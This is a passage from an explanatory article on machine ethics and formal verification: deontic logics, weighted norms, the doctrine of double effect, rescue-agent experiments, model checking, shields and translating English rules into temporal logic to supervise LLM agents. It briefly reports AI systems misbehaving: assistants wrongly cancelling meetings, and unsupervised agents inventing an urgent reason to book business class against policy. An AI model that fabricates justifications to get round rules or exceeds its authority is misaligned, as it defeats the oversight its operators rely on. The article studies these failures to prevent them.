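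Somebody still has to supply the priorities. Asimov's laws are ranked, but the ranking doesn't help with Ann and Ben because both duties come from the First Law. A common shortcut is to let specific rules override general ones. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* includes the example of a dog called Fido. You ought not to kill him, but you ought to if he is attacking a child.

Letting specific rules override general ones can go badly wrong with contrary-to-duty rules, which apply after someone has broken a duty. "If you kill someone, kill gently" is more specific than "do not kill", so a program might treat it as an exception, and a gentle murderer would have done nothing wrong. The designer has to mark which specific rules cancel a general duty and which are contrary-to-duty rules. Specificity also can't resolve a conflict between two equally specific duties. In *An Update Semantics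 for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), specific duties override general ones, but a conflict that this can't resolve still implies every statement about duties.

### Asking a person

A robot can also leave the choice to someone else, as the hospital robots do when they can't decide. For example, it could ask its human overseers whether to message Jones's patient, which wouldn't require designing a better logic first.

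A later system does more reasoning before it consults people. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider a program that receives reports from many other agents. They regard it as practically certain that some of these reports will contradict each other. The program weighs the competing arguments as they arrive and gives people a recommendation with its reasons.

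Asking takes time, which the parent of a choking child doesn't have. It also leaves open who should make the decision. The person on call might be Jones, who has just broken his own duty and may prefer that the patient hear nothing. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that people should be able to make a machine violate a norm if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. That may be reasonable when the person giving the order bears the consequences. But when the rule is against injury, someone else may get hurt, and the operator's acceptance of liability doesn't protect them.

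### Norms that depend on beliefs

So far, the facts have been known and only the duties have been in dispute. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, published in October, deal with conflicting norms and uncertain facts together. ("Doxastic" means "about beliefs".)

One approach starts from a much weaker logic than standard deontic logic (SDL), so something can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. Obligations apply only to single facts and actions, not to combinations such as "post the letter or burn it". This blocks Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, but it also prevents a designer from writing "save Ann or Ben" as one duty. Conditional norms are separate rules that let the program infer a duty when its condition is true, an inference that is difficult to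 support in logics based on rankings.

Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose Jones's duty to operate has weight 5, and the rule against telling the patient if he doesn't operate has weight 1. Once he has decided not to operate, the total is 6 if he tells her and 5 if he doesn't, so he should not tell her. Any positive weights give this answer, because violating both norms always adds up to more than violating the duty to operate alone.

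Their main example is a driverless car with an emergency vehicle coming up behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right to let the vehicle pass. The other, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The violations cost:

| Decision | Cyclist on the right | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

If the car can't tell whether there is a cyclist, it compares the worst cases, 2 and 1, and doesn't move right. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have been better.

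The logic can also make a norm depend on what the car believes. If the car doesn't know whether a cyclist is there, "Don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist" doesn't apply, but "Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" does. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the second, stricter wording. They also restrict the norm about emergency vehicles, so that the car must move right only if it believes one is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. This removes the conflict because the two norms never apply at the same time.

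If norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct, the decision that looks best to the agent is provably also best given the facts. But "best" here means breaking the fewest norms, by weight. If the road on the right is empty and the car can't tell, it stays where it is and breaks no norm, while the ambulance waits behind it. "Can't rule out" also sets a probability threshold of zero, so a car that could never be completely certain the road was empty would never make way.

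For norms of this kind, a program can quickly translate the decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some conditions are compulsory and each of the others has a penalty for breaking it. Efficient solvers exist for this problem, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested the translation.

The weights bring back the utility function that Weld and Etzioni had avoided. If the rule against injuring a cyclist has weight 10 and eleven minor traffic rules have weight 1 each, the car will injure the cyclist to avoid breaking all eleven. The designer can prevent this by giving the injury rule a weight greater than all the minor rules combined, but has to check this again whenever someone adds a rule.

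### When some harm is permissible

Weights treat harms of the same size alike, but many people also care about how a harm comes about. The doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle, allows some harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means of doing it. Lindner and colleagues included a version of it among the principles they tested on plans.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a version for a theorem prover. An action passes if:

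1. It is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its benefits outweigh its harms by more than a set amount, γ.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

They automated the first four conditions and left the fifth for later, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances.

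To apply the fourth condition, the program must test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one. It removes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still happens. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means.

They tried this on two trolley problems. In both, a trolley is about to kill two people on the main track. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push a third person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. Each death has a value of −1 and γ is 0.5, so reducing the deaths from two to one is a large enough gain in both cases.

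- **Switching:** If the third person is removed from the description, the trolley still goes down the side track and the two people still live. His death is a side effect, so switching passes.
- **Pushing:** If the third person is removed, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die. The harm to him is a means, so pushing fails.

Each simulation and check took about a second or less. The verdicts match the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large study in which people's answers to such dilemmas also followed it, regardless of their ethical background.

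The test for means is imperfect, especially when the good and bad effects involve the same object. Suppose a drug relieves a patient's pain but makes her feel sick. Removing the patient from the description also removes the relief, so the program could classify the sickness as a means to the relief and reject the drug.

The third condition is harder to apply outside a simulation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two driverless cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it. Only the other car passes the test, although both do the same thing. A checker therefore needs to know the system's intentions. This is easy with a classical planner, whose intention is its goal, but impossible with a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, unless the checker trusts what the system reports about itself.

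Their program also differs from the hospital proposal, which requires a robot to prove that an action is permitted. In this program, an action meets the first condition unless the program can prove that it is forbidden. If the designer forgets a rule, a hospital robot stops and waits, while this program may allow the action.

### Five rescue agents

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, published in September, measured what happens when agents settle conflicts in different ways. A user orders a rescue vehicle to save a particular person. On the way, the vehicle may come across other people who need help, and the shortest route may cross hazard zones that a norm forbids it to enter. They compared five agents, illustrated by a case in which the user assigns John, and two other people, Sheila and Max, also need rescuing:

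| Agent | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | follows the order and ignores everything else | drives straight to John through the hazards |
| Utilitarian | also makes detours that raise its utility score | drives through hazards to Sheila; John's deadline passes |
| Deontic | follows the order but avoids hazards | takes a safe route to John |
| Utilitarian-deontic (UD) | makes detours that raise the score, but avoids hazards | takes a safe route to Sheila; John's deadline passes |
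| Dutiful | as UD, but only if it can still save the assigned person | takes a safe route to John, then collects Max |

All five start with the same plan and differ only in the rules for changing it along the way. Before each move, the three agents that make detours look for someone within five cells. They imagine the state s′ in which they have picked that person up, and compare it with the current state s using this score:

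U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The UD agent makes a detour for person v if:

Allowed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

Allowed means that v is not in a hazard zone. The Dutiful agent has one more condition:

Allowed(s, v) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

CanStillSucceed means the vehicle can collect v and still reach the assigned person before the deadline. The Dutiful agent also makes at most one detour per mission.

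Muñoz-Avila and colleagues generated 1,000 random scenarios on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each scenario had five people to rescue, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle had 45 units of time to reach each person and could carry two at once. An ordinary move took one unit. In one version of the experiment, entering a hazard cell took five extra units. In the other version, entering one took no extra time but still counted as a violation.

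| Agent | Assigned rescues completed, with time penalty | Assigned rescues completed, no time penalty | Enters hazard zones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | yes |
| Utilitarian | the lowest of the five | 63.3% | yes |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | never |
| UD | relatively few | 50.7% | never |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | never |

With the penalty, the Deontic and Dutiful agents carried out their orders more often than the Amoral agent, whose only goal was to carry them out. Suppose the direct route to John is 30 moves long and crosses four hazard cells. With a penalty of 5 units per hazard cell, this route takes 30 + 4 × 5 = 50 units, so the Amoral agent misses the 45-unit limit. A safe route of 36 moves takes 36 units and arrives in time. Without the penalty, the direct route takes 30 units, so both routes are fast enough. The Amoral agent then gets a perfect score because no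 two cells are more than 38 moves apart, so its direct route is always within the limit.

The Deontic and Dutiful agents failed to complete about 19% of their assigned rescues in both versions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't break these failures down, but the layout may explain them. Five randomly placed hazard zones of 16 cells each cover about 18% of the 400-cell grid, allowing for overlaps. About the same share of the assigned people would be inside a hazard zone, where these agents refuse to go. If so, the rule against entering hazard zones makes the vehicle abandon most of the people in danger.

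The comparison between the UD and Dutiful agents is more informative, because the gap between them remained when the time penalty for hazards was removed. Both agents avoid hazards and help other people. Without the penalty, the Dutiful agent completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues, against 50.7% for UD. It also saved more people per mission (1.54 against 1.36), and with the penalty it saved the most of all five agents, so keeping a promise to one person didn't reduce the total number saved.

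This is weaker evidence against utilitarian reasoning than it may seem, because the score covers only the period until the new person is in the vehicle. Picking up Sheila adds 50 points and John's death subtracts 100, but his death isn't counted if it happens after she is picked up. An agent that looked further ahead might have driven past Sheila even without a rule about commitments.

The Dutiful agent can also make choices that many people would reject. It puts the user's order above the lives of everyone else, which reverses the priority of Asimov's first two laws. If it met two people it could easily save, but stopping would make it miss John, it would leave them both.

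Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for this one task, specifically in terms of victims and hazard zones. They point out that other tasks would need new rules. The grid also makes CanStillSucceed easy to calculate, because the map and the deadlines are given. In a burning building, a robot would have to estimate how long John could survive and whether the corridor to him was still open, and an error in either estimate could make it pass Sheila and still arrive too late for John.

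## Checking that an agent obeys the rule, including after it learns

The rescue agents' results cover only the 1,000 scenarios that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues generated. Model checking covers every run that a plan allows, if the plan has a finite number of states. It either proves that the plan has a given property or produces a run that violates that property.

### Model checking a small plan

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent now works around the clock instead of carrying out a single order. Its plan has five states, one of them forbidden:

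| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Idle | a new file fills the disk → Full |
| Full | the agent copies the file to tape → Copied; or the tape drive jams → Jammed |
| Copied | the agent deletes the file from the disk → Idle |
| Jammed | the agent tries the drive again → Full; or it deletes the file anyway → Lost |
| Lost (forbidden) | nothing |

To check "never Lost", a program keeps a list of states to visit, which at first contains only the starting state, Idle. It takes a state off the list, marks it as visited, and adds every state that can come next and isn't already visited or listed:

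1. Idle leads to Full, so Full goes on the list.
2. Full leads to Copied and Jammed, so both go on the list.
3. Copied leads only to Idle, which the program has already visited.
4. Jammed leads to Full, which it has also visited, and to Lost, which is forbidden. The search stops.

The program then retraces its steps and prints a counterexample, which is a run that ends in the forbidden state:

Idle → (a new file fills the disk) → Full → (the tape drive jams) → Jammed → (the agent deletes the file anyway) → Lost

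Someone testing the agent with a reliable tape drive would never have seen this run. If the designer removes the option of deleting the file anyway and repeats the check, the program visits Idle, Full, Copied and Jammed before its list is empty. This proves the property even for runs that go on forever, because no run can leave those four states.

The repaired plan still fails the property "whenever the disk is full, the agent eventually frees some space". No single state can violate this property, since the agent might always free the space later. But an endless run through a finite number of states must repeat some of them. The program therefore looks for a loop that the agent can enter after the disk fills up and in which it never frees space. Full → Jammed → Full is such a loop. In this counterexample, the agent retries a broken tape drive forever.

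Model checkers have caught dangerous mistakes in practice. Gordon mentions a system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes, in which a model checker found an error that would have made the vibrations worse.

### Two rovers and a lander

In Gordon's example of two rovers and a lander, the far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to the lander. Each machine has its own plan in the form of a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them:

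| Machine | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Far rover | collecting, delivering | collect, deliver |
| Intermediary rover | receiving, delivering | receive, deliver |
| Lander | transmitting, pausing, receiving | transmit, pause, receive |

At every step, each machine picks an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. A model checker has to check the three plans as one joint plan, which has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, one for each combination of the machines' states. The number of joint states grows exponentially as machines are added.

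One property is that the intermediary rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be receiving new data while sending old data to Earth. The other is that the lander must eventually receive after the far rover delivers. Gordon's model checker confirmed both. She doubted that most readers could confirm them by looking at the diagrams, even though the plans are tiny.

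### Which changes keep a plan safe

The machines also learn. Gordon assumed a form of evolutionary learning, in which an agent makes small changes to its plan and keeps those that work well. Checking the whole plan after every change could take too long, so she worked out which changes can't break a property that held before:

| Change to the plan | "Never p" | "Whenever p, eventually q" |
|---|---|---|
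| Remove an action or transition, or narrow the conditions for a transition | safe | safe |
| Redirect an action along another existing transition from the same state, or back to that state | safe for a single plan | may break |
| Redirect an action along a new transition to a different state | may break | may break |
| Add an action or transition, or widen the conditions for a transition | may break | may break |

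Removing options is safe because it only removes possible runs, so if every run had the property before, every remaining run still has it. For example, when the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action "transmit" without checking the property again.

Gordon's definition counts only runs that go on forever, so if a change leaves the agent with no available action in some state, a run that gets stuck there doesn't count as a violation. A rescue robot that got stuck halfway to an injured person could still satisfy "whenever someone is in danger, the robot eventually helps". Gordon asks the learner to check that the plan still allows at least one endless run, but other runs could still get stuck.

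In the disk-cleaning example, redirecting an action is safe for one kind of property but not the other. Suppose copying a file now leads back to Full instead of to Copied. The agent can't reach any new states, so it still never loses a file. But it may copy the same file forever without freeing any space.

With several agents, even the "never" property can break. Suppose the lander is transmitting while the intermediary rover receives. In the original plan, the lander then moves to its receiving state. Gordon considers a change that keeps it in its transmitting state instead, which makes this run possible:

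| Step | Far rover | Intermediary rover | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivers | receives | transmits |
| 2 | delivers | delivers | transmits |

The second step is forbidden. The change gave the lander no new actions or states, but it let the existing ones combine with the rover's in a new way. Of the changes in the table, only those that remove options stay safe when agents learn separately.

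### Rechecking only what changed

For the other changes, Gordon developed faster methods for repeating the check. If the property held before, any new violation must involve the changed part of the plan. One method therefore starts only from states where the change applies and that the original search reached. It first follows only the altered action, then searches as usual.

An even faster method works when a single plan widens the conditions for an existing transition. To recheck "never p", the program only has to make sure that none of the newly allowed actions is p. It doesn't need to search, because the transition leads to the same state as before.

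The corresponding test for "whenever p, eventually q" has two parts. First, no new action may be p, since that would require another q to follow. Second, if every action previously allowed on the transition was q, every new action must be q too. Otherwise, a run in which q used to occur at that transition might now never include it. A change that passes this test never breaks the property, but a harmless change may fail, because q might still occur later.

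Gordon tried these methods on random plans for three agents, with up to 45 states each. The joint plan then has 45³ = 91,125 states and 12 possible joint actions. These are the average times over 30 runs with the largest plans:

| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect one action | never | 0.40 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Redirect one action | eventually | 0.77 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
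| Widen a condition | never | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| Widen a condition | eventually | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

Gordon's reported speedup of half a billion times comes from the last row. It compares running a few simple tests with rebuilding and searching the entire combined automaton, which took about 48 minutes.

That baseline was unusually slow because the full check kept going after it found the first violation. None of the redirected actions broke a property, and the full check took less than a second. Some of the widened conditions did break one, and the check reported more than 12,000 violations per run on average, each of which could require another search. A designer who only wanted to know whether the change was safe could have stopped at the first violation.

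The fast test was also often wrong. It rejected 22 of the 30 changes, and 15 of those rejections were false alarms. Gordon replies that an agent can try a long series of changes in the time a full check takes to examine one. This makes sense if many different changes would work, but not if the agent needs one particular change that the test rejects.

### Constraints on a personal assistant

Gordon's automata describe what can happen but not how likely it is. The constraints in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* apply to Markov decision processes, which include probabilities. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the method in full, along with a system that people used every day.

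The system, Electric Elves, gave members of a research group at the University of Southern California software assistants called Fridays. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. It also had to decide when to act alone and when to ask.

The first version learned these decisions from examples, with poor results. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another asked its user about the weekly research meeting, got no answer within five minutes, and cancelled the meeting for everyone. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

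The second version used a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting, and users could add four types of constraint:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | the probability of ever reaching the state is 0 |
| Forbidden action | the probability of ever taking the action in a given state is 0 |
| Required state | the probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 |
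| Required action | the probability of eventually taking the action in a given state is 1 |

Some users, for example, forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime.

The usual way to find the best policy is value iteration. The program starts with a rough value for each state, then repeatedly updates it from the values of the states that could come next:

V(s) = max over actions a of [reward for a in s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

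Scerri and colleagues replaced the single number V(s) with three items: whether the agent might break a "forbidden" constraint from state s onward, which "required" constraints it is certain to satisfy, and the ordinary expected value. The program compares actions on the first item, then the second, and uses expected value only to break ties, so no reward, however large, can make it prefer an action that might break a forbidden constraint to one that won't.

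Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30, the user is running late, and noon is forbidden. At 11:45, the user's other constraints would leave Friday with only one option, a further delay to noon. The values might be:

| Action at 11:30 | Might it break a constraint? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by 30 minutes | yes, the meeting moves to noon | 9 |
| Delay by 15 minutes | yes, if the user is still late at 11:45 | 8 |
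| Ask the user | no | 6 |

Friday asks the user. The algorithm works backwards from noon and marks the 11:45 state as forbidden too, even though the 15-minute delay looks harmless by itself. This is how it avoids the doomed states that a planner can enter if it checks only the current state.

Scerri and colleagues proved that the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a "forbidden" constraint exactly when the starting state has no such mark. The proof is by induction on the number of steps to the nearest violation. If "forbidden" and "required" constraints conflict, the "forbidden" constraint takes priority, and the agent can tell the user of the conflict.

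The guarantee has the same weakness as a risk threshold of zero. If every action has some chance, however small, of leading to a forbidden state, all of them get the same mark, and the choice depends only on the other two items.

In the version Scerri and colleagues tested, combining ten constraints from different users also eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states and cut the time needed to find a policy by 28%.

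Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the switch to Markov decision processes, the Fridays never repeated the earlier disasters. Scerri and colleagues mostly credit the penalties in the reward function, such as a large one for wrongly cancelling a meeting, so the deployment is better evidence for careful planning than for the constraints. Unexpectedly, some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

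### Checking a robot's ethical choices

A robot among people can face far more situations than a calendar presents. One response is to check only the part of the robot that makes the final choice. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on a "governor" that uses a "consequence engine" to assess a robot's options and keeps only the most ethical.

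If the engine gives each of three options one of four labels ("nobody in danger", "robot in danger", "human in danger" or "human injured"), there are 4³ = 64 possible combinations. A model checker can try them all and confirm that the governor never picks an option when a better one is available. It doesn't need a model of the room, because the 64 cases cover everything the engine could predict.

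The proof therefore applies even when a prediction is wrong, but then it guarantees only that the robot chose well given that prediction. If the engine wrongly labels a collision "nobody in danger", the governor may choose the collision without contradicting the proof.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, considered unmanned vehicles. These must follow regulations and laws, but may also have to decide whether to obey a particular rule and make more complex ethical choices.

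Model checking also works with obligations. Shea-Blymyer reports an algorithm that checks formulas in Horty's logic, where an agent ought to do whatever all its optimal choices guarantee. Suppose a driverless car approaches a stop sign, and a designer assigns these values:

| Car's choice | Road clear | Another car crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 9 | 9 |
| Drive through | 8 | 0 |

Stopping is better in both cases, so the car ought to stop. A checker can confirm this and then check separately whether the controller stops the car. If the designer had given driving through on a clear road a value of 10, neither choice would dominate and the car would have no duty to stop. A failed check can therefore reveal a mistake in the values as well as in the controller.

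However, the logic can't properly express a duty that nobody can fulfil. If the brakes have failed and no available action will stop the car, the car has no duty to stop under this logic. A program checking for broken duties at that moment would find none, so an investigator would have to look at an earlier time, when someone could still have repaired the brakes.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

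In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns which actions earn the most reward. A car could learn to stop at stop signs this way, by imitating drivers who do. Shea-Blymyer objects that such training gives no direct way to enforce a norm, or to predict how changing the training data would affect the car's behaviour.

Another option is to put a separate program between the agent and the world. Shea-Blymyer mentions one system that uses deontic logic to supervise a learning agent. A shield, a related device, blocks actions that could lead to a violation and lets the agent choose among the rest. If the shield is used during training, the agent can learn to do its job with only the permitted actions. This helps with Gordon's worry that blocking an action at the last moment may ruin a plan that depended on it.

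Building a shield from a temporal-logic rule takes three ingredients:

1. a model of how actions change the world;
2. an automaton that keeps track of whether the rule still holds;
3. a way to solve a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent chooses their outcomes.

The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in states from which it can obey the rule whatever the opponent does. According to *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), the computation needed to prepare a shield grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state and action spaces, which severely limits its use. People also have to build and test the model. If the agent learns the model instead, its training takes longer.

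Checking a much simpler model can reduce the computation needed. In a doctoral thesis, Mason (2018) introduced "assured reinforcement learning", which builds a small Markov decision process containing only what matters for safety. A program finds and verifies a policy for this small model, and that policy then limits what the agent may do during and after training.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to make a round trip, and the limit on its total risk of a collision is 2%. It could use a corridor with a 3% risk each way or one with a 0.5% risk:

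- Busy corridor: 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%
- Quiet corridor: 1 − 0.995² ≈ 1.0%

The verified policy requires the robot to take the quiet corridor, and the robot learns by trial and error how to drive along it. The small model needs only a few states, although the robot may have millions of possible positions and speeds. But the 0.5% figure must be accurate for whatever driving style the robot learns. Mason also developed a version that can revise the constraints if the initial knowledge is wrong.

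### Verifying a model that the agent learned

Agents increasingly learn their own world models, which predict what their actions will do. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that checking an agent once, after training, is not enough if its surroundings and goals keep changing. The paper proposes that agents learn models that a program can verify, and that verification continue as they learn. It sets out a research programme and does not test a complete system.

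A proof about a learned model says little about the world unless someone knows how far the two can differ. Suppose a model checker finds a 1% chance of collision during a trip of 30 steps. At each step, the model may misjudge the probability of any event by up to 0.1 percentage points. These errors can add up, so the real chance could be as high as:

1% + 30 × 0.1% = 4%

With a limit of 2%, the robot passes the check in its model but might fail in the warehouse.

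The error may also be much larger in places the robot has rarely visited. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence. Existing estimates of model error tend to be conservative, and many assume that the agent's data stays the same or already covers every state, neither of which is true once the robot changes its route.

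Safe policy improvement, one method that Delgrange wants to extend, keeps every world model that is consistent with the data so far. The agent adopts a new policy only if it is better under all of them. Suppose the robot's current route takes 60 seconds, while the shortcut takes 40 seconds if it is empty and 90 if there are forklifts. If the data fits both possibilities, the robot keeps its current route. This is safe, but the agent needs a lot of data before it can change anything, and Delgrange notes that the method works mainly for small problems with data collected in advance.

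### What a proof covers

Model checking proves that a model has a property, but the proof usually doesn't cover the sensors that connect the model to the world. Gordon's three machines stay coordinated because each one detects what the others do. If dust hid the lander from the rover, the rover might move to the wrong state and deliver during a transmission, even though both were following plans that had passed the check.

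A plan can also satisfy "whenever p, eventually q" just because p never happens in it. In her experiments, Gordon made random plans satisfy such properties by removing every action that counted as p. Similarly, a rescue robot passes "whenever someone is in danger, the robot eventually helps" if its model has no way to represent danger. A designer can catch this by also checking that p is possible.

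No check of this kind can show that the designer chose the right property. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) points out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argues that asking the people affected for their values doesn't guarantee that a system is correct. Even without a dilemma, a designer can easily leave something out. The Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was applying its learned rule correctly, so a model checker that tested it against that rule would have found no violation.

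## Translating rules written in English into formal ones

People usually write in English what a robot must never do, and someone then has to translate each sentence into a property that a program can check. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues gave that job to logicians, because nobody could simply give a robot Asimov's laws in English and tell it to obey. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote roboticists' 2009 response to the suggestion of using Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

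Language models have removed this obstacle. A designer can now put an English rule in a model's instructions and leave the model to follow it, or have a second model judge each action the first one proposes. A model can also translate the rule into logic once, and an ordinary program can then check every action against the translation.

Showing a language model a formula does not replace evaluating the formula with a program. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether runs obeyed seven kinds of rule about the order of events. The models received each rule in informal English, in precise English, or in precise English with the formula added. None of these versions reliably improved their accuracy. However, the models were very good at judging whether a single fact was true.

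### One rule, translated by hand

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent, whose rule is "do not delete files that have no backup", is now a language model. It acts by writing tool calls, each with a tool's name and arguments, such as `delete(paper.tex)`, and ordinary software executes them. The calls and their results, in order, form a trace. The rule must be translated into a formula that is true or false of a trace.

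Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, build such formulas from tests that a program can settle by looking at the trace. Examples are whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or a result matches a pattern, and how many times the agent has made a call. Suppose our agent can archive a file to tape, edit it, delete it, list what is on the tape, and erase a copy from the tape. A first translation, for every file x, might be:

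¬delete(x) W archive(x)

W means "weak until". The agent may not delete x until it has called archive on x, and if it never calls archive on x, it may never delete x. The formula accidentally settles three things that the English left open, even though it looks reasonable.

One question is what counts as deleting. The formula covers only the delete tool. If the agent could also run system commands, it could destroy the paper with `rm paper.tex`. The designer could ban commands that contain both "rm" and the file's name, but `rm *.tex` deletes the paper without naming it. Saving an empty document over the paper also destroys its contents. But if the designer counts every save as a deletion, the agent needs a new backup before each edit. Suppose she gives the agent no access to system commands and decides that editing isn't deleting.

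The designer also has to decide what counts as a backup. The first formula accepts any call to archive, even one that failed, but it blocks the deletion of a file that another program copied to tape, because the agent's trace contains no archive call. She can replace archive(x) with saved(x), which becomes true when archiving succeeds or when the tape listing shows a copy of the current version.

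Finally, the backup has to be in time. Under the first formula, a single archive call is enough forever. The agent could archive the paper on Monday, rewrite it on Tuesday and delete it on Wednesday, and Tuesday's work would be lost. The ban on deleting therefore has to start again after every edit, and whenever the agent erases the copy on tape. The finished rule has two parts:

¬delete(x) W saved(x)

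□((edit(x) ∨ erase(x)) → (¬delete(x) W saved(x)))

| Run | First formula | Finished rule | Work lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive, delete | allows | allows | no |
| archive (drive jams), delete | allows | blocks | yes, if allowed |
| archive, edit, delete | allows | blocks | yes, if allowed |
| list the tape (current copy found), delete | blocks | allows | no |
| archive, delete, erase the tape copy | allows | allows | yes |

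The last run violates neither version. Whether it breaks the English rule depends on whether a copy on tape counts as a "file", which the rule doesn't specify.

Checking the finished rule takes very little computation. For each file, the program stores only whether the agent may delete it. This value starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the file is saved, and returns to "no" after an edit or an erasure. Xiao and colleagues compile their formulas into small automata of this kind and use each one both to block calls as they happen and to grade recorded runs.

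### How often a model gets it right

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the formula the user intended. Output with invalid syntax always counts as wrong, and so does a valid formula with a different meaning. Software can detect syntax errors, but errors in meaning are harder to detect because nobody has written down the intended formula, and the user may not have considered every situation it should cover.

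*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that language models often translate a requirement correctly within a few attempts when it divides clearly into a trigger, a response and a period of time. The models needed only a few examples in the prompt and no special training. They still had trouble with one short requirement, which allowed only the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. They often wrote a formula that covered the talker but left out the listeners, or the reverse.

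*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) would class this as a failure of coverage, which means that every relevant requirement appears in the formal version. It also asks for faithfulness, which means that the original text justifies every formal rule. To test faithfulness, a model translates each formal rule back into English without seeing the original, since it might otherwise repeat the original instead of describing the rule. The model then compares the two. A good back-translation of our first formula would be "the agent may not delete a file before calling the archive tool on it". Someone comparing this with the original could notice that calling a tool is not the same as having a backup.

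Back-translation works fairly well on rules about who may do what with which data. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model fills in a fixed template for each sentence, and a conventional program turns the template into a formal rule. The rules were faithful for 95.7% of sentences, compared with at most 90.3% for the other systems tested. Back-translation caught 94.6% of the errors that the researchers inserted, but only 84% (26 of 31) of those the system made itself.

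At 95.7%, a policy of 100 sentences would still contain about four wrong rules. The answer key also had mistakes. For "patients can view their upcoming appointments", the reference label was only "appointment", which would cover past appointments too.

### Supervising agents at work

Company procedures are a good test for translation because they already exist in English and an agent has to follow them over many steps. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, translate a procedure manual into formal rules and then use the rules to supervise an agent. Their example is a manual for booking business trips:

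1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Don't book a flight for a trip under 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

Unsupervised agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. Others never booked anything.

The first rule has the same form as the backup rule: no booking from x to y until the agent has checked the distance from x to y. It has to mention the cities, since otherwise checking Toronto to Chicago would also allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The second rule becomes:

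□(short(x, y) → □¬flight(x, y))

An agent could satisfy both by checking the distance and then stopping, so a further formula requires that a booking eventually succeed, where "eventually" means before the agent ends the session.

The third rule limits both the details and the timing of a call. Anand and colleagues give it to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions on numbers, text and other data can all be true together. If the agent asks for business class without a good reason, the solver can suggest economy.

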